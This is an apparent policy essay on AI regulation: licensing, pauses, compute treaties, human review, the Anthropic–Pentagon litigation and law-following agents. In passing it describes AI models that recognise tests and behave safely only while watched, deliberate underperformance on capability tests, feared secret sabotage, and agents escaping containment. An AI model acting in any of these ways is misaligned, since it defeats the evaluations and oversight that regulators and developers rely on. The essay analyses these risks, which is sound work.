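The Trump administration has built something like licensing without a statute. In June it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block releases (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). But by mid-July the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration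 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had not published its framework. Companies therefore can't tell from any public document which models the system covers, what evidence counts or where to appeal.

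OpenAI has proposed a weaker arrangement, in which the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The institute adds that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

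### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to industries that already need permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a particular illness after controlled trials in patients, and can have a bad batch recalled. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a tester would need about three million conversations without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million. Even then, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100 failures daily. The tests would also have to resemble real use, but a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

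Aviation regulators require that any failure that would destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No prototype flies that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of parts and the ways those parts interact. They cannot do this for an AI model, because its weights have no such parts. Regulators can also ground aircraft, as they did around the world within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2019. The two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are also a warning about delegating approval, because the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification.

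A nuclear licence covers one reactor on one site, and few organisations can make the fuel, but a developer can copy an AI model onto thousands of computers in an afternoon.

These industries are a good argument for an independent body that can refuse permission, but they don't show what test it should apply. Until researchers agree on one, licences should focus on things inspectors can check, such as how well a developer guards its weights and isolates its tests, and whether it keeps logs that agents can't alter. A single approval isn't enough, because developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed "continuous" testing, with closer review of models that show dangerous capabilities. Roll Call reports that she left the penalties to be negotiated later.

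### A conditional pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The companies carried on. The proposed pause would have ended after six months whether or not anyone had made the systems safer. A conditional pause instead starts when a model reaches a specified level of danger and ends when its developer meets a specified safety condition.

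Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Under the bill, CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The California recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors.

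If developers were limited to one doubling a year in METR's time horizon, a developer whose best model had a horizon of 27 hours could reach 54 hours a year later, instead of about 270 at the current rate. METR's trend is more reliable than any single measurement, but a developer could train its model to underperform on the test, and evaluators might run out of tasks long enough to measure the model's horizon. Computing power is easier to measure, though better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

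The condition for ending the pause is harder to write. If the law required proof that a model was safe, the pause would never end, because nobody knows how to prove that. The pause might end too early if the law required only a passed test, since a model that recognised the test could pass by behaving safely only while being tested.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026 also seeks a freeze. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

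Inspectors cannot test for superintelligence before it exists, so a ban has to limit something they can measure earlier. In late 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and well below what many existing models used. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would make the computing limit useless. In the United States, the research restriction would face a constitutional challenge because some courts have treated computer code as protected speech.

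The best argument for a prohibition is that it is the only measure that does not depend on anyone finding a reliable safety test. It also gives up the most benefits, so the case for it depends almost entirely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

### Why a national ban may only move development

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of a foreign rival and Congress bans them from going further. The rival reaches their level six months later and keeps going. The ban has delayed further advances by half a year, or more if the rival was copying American methods, but the most dangerous stage of development now takes place where American law doesn't apply. Researchers and investors may move there too.

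The United States has more influence abroad than this suggests, because a few companies, mostly American or in allied countries, make the most advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. Export controls can slow a rival that depends on those chips, though some chips get through anyway. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing about it.

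### What an international agreement would need

States would first have to agree on a limit they could measure. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers capped their total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, which are hard to hide. They didn't cap the number of cruisers, so they built more of those instead. A limit on training computation could similarly push developers towards models that use more computation when they answer.

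Verification could begin with the chips. Manufacturers would register each one, owners would declare where it was, and inspectors would visit data centres to compare the declarations with what they found. Large sites use so much electricity and cooling that satellites and power records can help to find undeclared ones. The time a secret training run would take is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

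Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. Someone secretly using 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations but only about a month to reach 10^24. The stricter the limit, the smaller the hidden site that inspectors have to find. The draft treaty therefore requires supervision of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a number that would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit. Newer chips and better methods shorten all these times, so states would have to keep revising the numbers.

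Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are doing. They could examine logs, rerun samples of the work to check that the results match, or restrict the connections between groups of chips so that nobody could combine them for one large run. Companies and armies would resist, because this access could reveal trade secrets or military work.

A breach must also have consequences. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave governments a reason to join by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Parties to an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips to states that broke it or never signed. Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 article for *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under that policy, a mistaken inspection report could start a war, so an agreement that relied on force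 would need far better verification than one that relied on trade.

### What states have agreed so far

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty for states that ratify it. These states must identify and reduce risks from AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate. They must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban, but each government decides for itself. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each state may choose its own measures for other companies. The convention excludes national defence, lets states exempt national security work, and largely exempts research and development. It doesn't limit model training or provide for inspectors.

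The United Nations has created forums to discuss AI but has not imposed limits on it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can order a state to do anything, and the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

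### Incumbents, mistakes and abuse of power

Licensing may protect the companies that already lead. A compliance cost of $20 million is 2% of a $1 billion training run, but it could bankrupt a start-up that has raised $30 million. Legislators can largely solve this by exempting developers below a high threshold. It is harder to limit large companies' influence over the rules. Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. It would also make releases difficult to block, which suggests that an incumbent may gain more from weak federal rules than from demanding ones.

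A pause that sets an absolute ceiling on capability lets slower companies catch up with the leader, while one that caps every company's growth equally preserves the leader's lead.

Regulators also make mistakes, and they have a reason to err towards refusal. An official who approves a disastrous model will be blamed for it. If an official blocks a model that would have found a treatment, the patients who die waiting for that treatment will never know. American regulators authorised no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of this, but coal plants, which kill far more people for the same amount of electricity, kept running. Deadlines for decisions would limit such errors, as would a law that lapsed after a few years unless Congress renewed it. But if a missed deadline means automatic approval, a government can disable the system by cutting the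 regulator's budget until it cannot decide in time.

A government could also use these powers to reward friendly companies, punish critics or keep the best models for itself. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from AI companies to the government, which the White House has achieved without new legislation. Officials can therefore intervene in release decisions even without a licensing law. A statute could make their power safer by listing the risks that justify a refusal, requiring written reasons and letting a judge examine secret evidence quickly. It would also have to forbid officials from pressuring companies outside that procedure. Otherwise, a president who disliked the legal outcome could keep using the informal system.

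## Laws against gradual harm and concentrated power

Suppose a city welfare office with 1,000 caseworkers replaces 50 of them with AI every year, mostly as people retire. Claimants get faster answers and taxpayers save money. After 19 years, 50 caseworkers remain, too few to run the office without the system. If a mayor then orders the office to cut off benefits in a district that voted for the other party, hardly anyone is left who could refuse.

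Laws built around accidents would miss this, because in 19 years the city broke no rule and had no incident to report. A court could act once the mayor gave the order, but by then the city would depend on the system. Sahoo and Chhawacharia similarly argue that the EU's AI Act and recent American executive orders concentrate on harm to individuals and neglect damage to democratic institutions.

To prevent such harm, a legislature has to interrupt the process that leads to it while many people are still benefiting. The table shows four ways to do this.

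| Response | Process it is meant to interrupt | Already in law | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve decisions for people | Officials and professionals lose the chance to refuse | EU data protection law; California's rule on health insurance denials | A general list of decisions that no government may delegate |
| Limit government use of AI | The state gains power over citizens without needing their cooperation | EU bans on certain uses; city council approval in parts of the US | A national legislature's consent before major deployments |
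| Build agents that refuse unlawful orders | Machines do what human staff would have refused to do | No general requirement | Legal duties for AI agents, especially in government |
| Spread economic power | Wealth from AI buys influence, which brings more wealth | Competition law, taxes, a few public funds | Public or individual stakes in AI companies |

### Decisions reserved for people

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to decide when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Congress has also declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

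Requiring a human to sign off on automated decisions does little if the human always agrees. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, a rule that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

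A perfect reviewer will agree 99% of the time with a system that is right 99% of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. An inspector could test for carelessness by planting wrong recommendations in the files. If the reviewers catch only 10 out of 200, their approval is almost worthless. Workload is another clue, since someone who signs 400 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each.

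The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare, require more than a signature. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-trust it, and override it. But the Act sets no minimum rate at which they must catch errors. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

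Real human review is expensive, and where AI decides better than people, some overrides will make the result worse. A tax office gives up very little by letting software check arithmetic, but it makes sense to reserve for people those decisions in which the power to refuse matters as much as accuracy, such as imprisoning someone, using force or removing a voter from the register.

### Limits on what governments may do with AI

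Some uses of AI are dangerous even when a careful official is in charge. The AI Act has banned several since February 2025, including "social scoring", which means treating people badly without justification because of a score based on their behaviour or character. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, and normally need approval from a court or independent authority first. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a government's power is greatest.

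Legislative consent is another kind of limit. San Francisco has required approval from its elected supervisors for new surveillance technology since 2019. In 2024, voters loosened the rule so that police could try a new tool for up to a year before seeking approval. Police may come to rely on a tool in that time, and supervisors will then find it harder to take away than to refuse at the start.

A national version might require a vote before AI took over a large share of the work of the police, the tax authority or the army. The difficult case is a ruling party that has a majority and wants more control. A two-thirds requirement would help if the majority were narrow. So would an expiry date, because the deployment would end unless the legislature renewed it. Neither would stop a party that won almost every seat. Outsiders could judge whether the vote was a real check by counting how often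 legislators rejected or amended a proposal, since their consent would be empty if they never did.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the United States, many limits on military AI come from the Defense Department's own policies and its contracts with suppliers. A 2026 dispute tested whether a supplier could hold the department to such a limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

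Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law did not anticipate.

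Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that other vendors had never raised these concerns and would never have a veto over the department. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the department to label the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the label lets the government exclude a company that might expose it to spying or sabotage.

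The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

- On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's order and the label under one statute.
- On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label under the other statute.
- On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the block permanent.
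- On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one.
- On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the label became final, a senior official had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

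The appeals court gave the department much more latitude. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also rejected the free speech and due process claims (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

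Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case. No decision had been reported by early December.

Neither court decided whether the military may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without human control. Lin's ruling protects a company that criticises the government, but leaves the department free to choose another supplier. The department has done so, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move away from Anthropic was nearly complete. Even while the department used Claude, the restrictions were only written terms. Lin's order notes that Anthropic could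 not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

A supplier's refusal therefore limits the state only if every capable supplier refuses. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be 59%. Hegseth's objection to a corporate veto also deserves an answer, because nobody elected Anthropic, and another company might use the same leverage to protect its profits or political friends. A statute is a better place for these limits because it would bind every supplier and the department.

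Congress has considered a narrower step. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War summary judgment* (2026), a July forum post, describes language in a defence bill that would forbid the government to label a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. This would make refusal safer for companies but leave the surveillance itself unregulated.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

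The phrase "all lawful uses" would be more reassuring if the AI itself refused unlawful ones. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed such "law-following AI", mainly with government in mind. An agent would serve its user loyally within the law but would refuse, for example, to destroy records that a court had demanded.

Kolt and colleagues treat this as part of a wider field they call legal alignment, which also borrows judges' methods of interpretation and legal concepts for managing trust and cooperation. They show that a designer would face many choices, including whose laws the agent should follow. An agent that an American company runs on Irish servers for a user in Turkey could fall under three legal systems, not counting those of other places where affected people live. The designer must also decide how the agent reads a law. If a statute requires a warrant to "search a home",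 an agent that followed the literal words might let police use purchased phone data to reconstruct what a family does at home in the evenings, while one that followed the statute's purpose would ask for a warrant.

Judges disagree about this too. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

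It is harder to decide what an agent should do before any court has ruled. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a crude automated method, now known as Robodebt, to claim debts from more than 400,000 welfare recipients. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would be unlawful without new legislation, but the government conceded this only in a 2019 court case. An agent that accepted the ministry's view of the law would have sent every debt letter, but relying on its developer's view instead would have given a private company the veto Hegseth complained about.

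A third approach is for the agent to predict how a court would rule, and to stop and ask when the answer is unclear and the action is large or hard to reverse. In Australia, this might have led to a few disputed debts instead of hundreds of thousands. But someone independent would have to answer quickly. American federal courts don't give advisory opinions, so Congress would need to create another body to do it.

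That body would also have to deal with many mistaken refusals. Suppose a ministry gives its agents a million orders a year, 100 of them unlawful. If the agents refuse 99% of the unlawful orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones, about 1,000 of their 1,100 refusals will be wrong. Officials who could override refusals themselves would soon do it by habit. An independent reviewer could manage the caseload, which would be only four or five refusals each working day. Measuring the same two error rates is a good way to test an agent before a ministry adopts it, provided the agent can't tell it is being tested.

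Requiring AI agents to follow the law does not protect people from oppressive orders that are lawful. Suppose a parliament authorises the police to buy phone-location records and list everyone who attended an opposition rally, and the courts uphold the law. A law-following agent would produce the list in an afternoon. Thousands of officers doing the same work by hand would take longer, and some might refuse or warn the press. Copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so a mistake in either direction would affect every case at once.

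If agents could refuse whatever they judged immoral, the companies that train them would decide what counts as immoral. A short public list of orders that no agent may carry out, written into a constitution or a statute that is hard to amend, would be more legitimate. Agents should also refuse openly rather than pretend to comply, since the D.C. Circuit's majority feared secret sabotage. These rules would not restrain a government that trains its own obedient agents. Law-following AI would be most useful against an official who breaks the law in a country whose courts still work.

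Requiring AI agents to obey the law remains a proposal. Kolt and colleagues find some support for it in the California and New York statutes, which refer to AI conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. But those statutes put duties on developers, not on AI agents.

### Spreading economic power

Even a government that obeys the law may come to depend on a few companies that own most of the AI. Competition law can keep one company from shutting out the rest. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. But if a court split a dominant AI company into five, the new companies might still need very few workers and could lobby together for the same laws. More competition could also make each company less willing to delay a risky release.

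Taxes can move money from those companies to everyone else, and Korinek and Lockwood's proposal to tax consumption would keep revenue coming in if wages shrank. But government payments don't replace the bargaining power workers have because they can strike, and people who live on those payments have only their votes to withhold.

Public ownership has a similar weakness. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's highest court upheld the cut because the state constitution protected the fund's capital but not the payments. A fund would also have to be enormous to pay large dividends. If a national fund owned a tenth of AI companies worth $5 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each of 340 million Americans would receive about $59. Paying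 everyone $10,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of $85 trillion. Whoever controlled the shareholder votes of a fund that size would have extraordinary power over the economy.

Giving the shares directly to citizens avoids that, but citizens may sell them. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher exchangeable for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Voting shares that people could not sell would keep ownership spread out for longer, though most small shareholders don't vote. Judging any of these measures requires looking at who controls the votes as well as how much income each household gets, because a country could halve its income gap while ten people still chose the directors of every AI company.

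### Measuring a slow loss of influence

Each safeguard could pass its own test while people's overall influence declined. Sahoo and Chhawacharia suggest tracking the integrity of elections, the quality of public debate, effects on marginalised groups and the performance of the oversight system, and revising the danger thresholds every year. Nobody has yet tested their framework on real cases. The indicators could also look normal for a long time in a place like the welfare office, which ran smoothly until the mayor's order.

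An annual drill would reveal more. The office could process a week's claims without AI while the auditor recorded how many it finished and how many of its decisions were later overturned on appeal. If the number finished fell from 90% of normal to 30% over ten years, the city would know that it was losing the ability to do the work without AI. An auditor could also slip in a fictitious unlawful order to see whether any person or machine refused it.

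Governments could learn more by introducing systems in stages. If a country gave a new system to half its districts, chosen at random, and made the rest wait three years, it could compare the two groups' errors, successful appeals and number of staff able to do the work unaided. It would have to plan this before the rollout, because the comparison requires districts that don't yet have the system.

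## Should these risks shape the law now?

### The case for acting before a disaster

Legislators can wait for a mistake to happen before writing a rule if people can repair the damage. The release of an engineered virus or of model weights can't be undone, so supporters of early legislation argue that rules on both have to exist beforehand.

Legislation also takes a long time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2026, more than five years later. Even if the US Congress passed a law quickly, officials would need time to write the rules to implement it. According to a July summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write three sets of rules.

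Governments also need people who can judge a developer's safety tests, secure computers for this work, and agreements with companies about sharing secrets. No legislature can create all this in the week after an attack, and a law written that quickly would probably be poor. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

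On September 16, 2026, ten House members from both parties cited recent incidents in a letter urging House leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (quoted in Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By early December, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

These arguments better support building the capacity to act than imposing any particular restriction. A bad rule can also be hard to undo, because companies organise their work around it and officials come to depend on it.

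### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harm

Legislative time and research money are limited, and a hearing about extinction takes time that could go to helping people whom faulty software has denied a loan or a welfare payment. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The paper also raises a complaint on behalf of poorer countries. One of its authors has argued that rich people who dwell on extinction attract investment to the digital economy while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

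In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

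The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller increase could easily be due to chance.

One exception came in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

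The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. But they measured opinions right after people read the headlines, and nobody measured the effect on legislators' time or research budgets, which the objection is also about. The legislative record is somewhat reassuring, because the state AI bills that Curl and Rozenshtein counted in 2025 covered deepfakes and biased decisions as well as rogue AI.

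Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that governments need not choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks. Their proposal for systemic regulation covers discrimination as well as disasters, and some duties help with both. An investigator could use tamper-proof logs, for example, to find out why an agent attacked another company or why a hiring tool rejected older applicants. Other duties address only one kind of harm. A laboratory test of whether an AI system can help someone make biological weapons costs money but does not protect job applicants from discrimination.

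Campaigners for laws to prevent AI catastrophes have a different reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigns discuss jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. These findings are useful for persuasion but are not evidence about how large the risk of extinction is.

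### Waiting for better evidence

One view is that governments should wait, or at most collect information, because the evidence is still weak. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. The one large laboratory trial with novices found no clear sign that chatbots helped them through the steps of making a virus, and well-informed forecasters differ by a factor of eight on the chance of extinction. A legislature that acts on such evidence may burden a lot of harmless work to prevent a catastrophe that would never have happened. It may also choose the wrong measure of danger, as the EU arguably did with a computing threshold that soon covered models well behind the frontier.

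Waiting doesn't by itself produce evidence, because developers hold most of it and decide what to publish. The Institute for Law & AI held a public discussion with the think tank CSIS on August 24, 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at the Institute for Law & AI, said there that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate, and a government able to respond before the next major incident. Someone who thinks there is too little evidence for strict rules therefore has a good reason to support a duty to disclose.

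Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, build a middle course on this point. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while quickly acquiring the institutions, information and legal powers they might need later. In a short statement of the idea, Bullock (2026) contrasts it with leaving companies to regulate themselves and with restricting developers until they prove their systems safe. The strategy relies on four assumptions, which the Institute for Law & AI lists:

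- AI might bring a change as great as the industrial revolution within ten years;
- nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle them;
- a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight;
- building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait until the danger is unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". They don't try to prove the first assumption, but it is easier to accept in late 2026 than it was two years earlier. The history of the AI Act supports the fourth. The third is the most open to dispute, because some lawyers think ordinary courts are enough. Those lawyers could still accept much of the programme, since courts also need evidence.

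The strategy's main weakness is that a government may not use the powers it has prepared. Congress knew a great deal about the Hugging Face breach by August and had passed nothing four months later. Officials may also use emergency powers for other purposes. If a danger gives no warning, as with a secret biological weapon, the government may have no chance to switch from preparing to acting.

Two scholars who disagree about how much to regulate AI have suggested another way to handle the timing. Congress would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. The Institute for Law & AI calls this an "automatability trigger". In the scholars' example, a law against exporting dangerous models would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary found a system that could identify which models the law covered, with error rates of at most 1%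 and a cost of at most $10,000 per check.

AI that can do this is presumably quite advanced, so the rule would be unlikely to take effect much too early. Supporters of regulation would get a commitment that is hard to withdraw, and opponents would get a delay and a limit on costs. But as the scholars admit, a secretary who disliked the law could never make the finding. A model might also become dangerous in biology before any cheap system could detect the danger.

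### Whether existing law is enough

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should mostly leave AI to existing law. He finds the same cycle in the history of the printing press, magazines and elevators: people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. Meanwhile, he argues, the general law of injuries, contracts and crime keeps working, because it still covers fraud and harm when they involve a new technology.

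Much of his case is about the weaknesses of legislatures. They can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge that a detailed rule requires. A few companies have much more at stake in each clause than any one citizen does, so they lobby harder and shape the rules meant to restrain them. The procedure for changing an agency's rule is so slow and legally risky that the rule becomes outdated, a process called ossification. General laws also apply to everyone, including people the government dislikes.

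Events in 2026 support parts of this argument. California sued OpenAI under business-practice and public-nuisance laws that long predate AI. The government's treatment of Anthropic also makes the point about political favour hard to dismiss.

Dickinson's examples make fear of technology look foolish partly because magazines and novels turned out to be mostly harmless. Steamboats were more dangerous, and their boiler explosions killed more than 2,000 Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century. Victims and their families could sue under ordinary law, but that didn't solve the problem, and neither did the first statute written for it, a weak one that Congress passed in 1838. The number of deaths fell after Congress required federal inspections and licences for engineers in 1852.

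Liability also works much worse for a catastrophe than for an exploding boiler, because a developer can't pay for a loss far larger than its assets. Courts depend on evidence, and a reporting statute can require companies to create it and hand it over.

Dickinson's warnings are more useful as advice on drafting than as a reason to do nothing. A duty to tell the truth about safety testing would still make sense in ten years, but a statute that listed particular tests might be out of date before it took effect. Dickinson accepts that new law is sometimes necessary and wants it to be "rare, modest, and general". A short reporting duty could fairly easily be modest and general.

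### Innovation, large firms and China

Technology laws have sometimes done a lot of unintended damage. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen estimated that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones arrived. Large companies can afford lawyers to help them comply, so such laws may leave them with fewer competitors. In the United States, differing state rules could add to the cost of compliance. Ball, the OpenAI executive, writes in a draft federal statute that a "proliferating patchwork" of state rules on how companies design, train and release models discourages innovation and harms start-ups and open-source developers most. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones may overtake them, which would give China more influence over how the world uses AI.

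The data protection law applied to almost every app, however small its maker. The frontier statutes cover only companies that train the largest models, and most of their duties begin at $500 million in revenue, which gives start-ups below that line a small advantage over the leaders. The patchwork of state laws is also less of a burden than one might expect from the number of bills, because New York copied most of California's law. Where the two differ, as on the deadline for reporting incidents, a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. Compliance would be much harder if one state required what another prohibited.

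How much a law helps China depends on what the law requires. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI, and disclosure costs it $10 million. If progress is proportional to spending, the company loses 0.1% of a year's progress, or about nine hours. A six-month pause would erase a six-month lead. Requiring companies to secure their model weights may protect their lead, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once. China also restricts its own AI companies.

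The objection therefore has little force against reporting duties, more against licensing and a great deal against a national ban.

### Building resilience instead

Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Hospitals can keep backup systems, software companies can fix flaws quickly, laboratories can check who is ordering dangerous genetic material, and governments can stockpile masks and vaccines. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They hold a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. In their view, AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but how fast it affects society will depend on how fast people and organisations change, which leaves time to reform institutions.

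Resilience doesn't depend on controlling any particular model, which is its great advantage. A backup power supply works whether an attacker used an American model, a foreign one or no AI at all. Officials also don't have to predict which model will be dangerous or settle how likely a catastrophe is. Better defences against disease, for example, would be worth having anyway.

Governments can share this work with businesses and civil society. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which draws on interviews and five simulated crises, examines how these groups could make up for gaps in government action. It describes three roles for them: managing risks when they build and use AI, giving developers market incentives to be safer, and supporting public trust while AI changes society.

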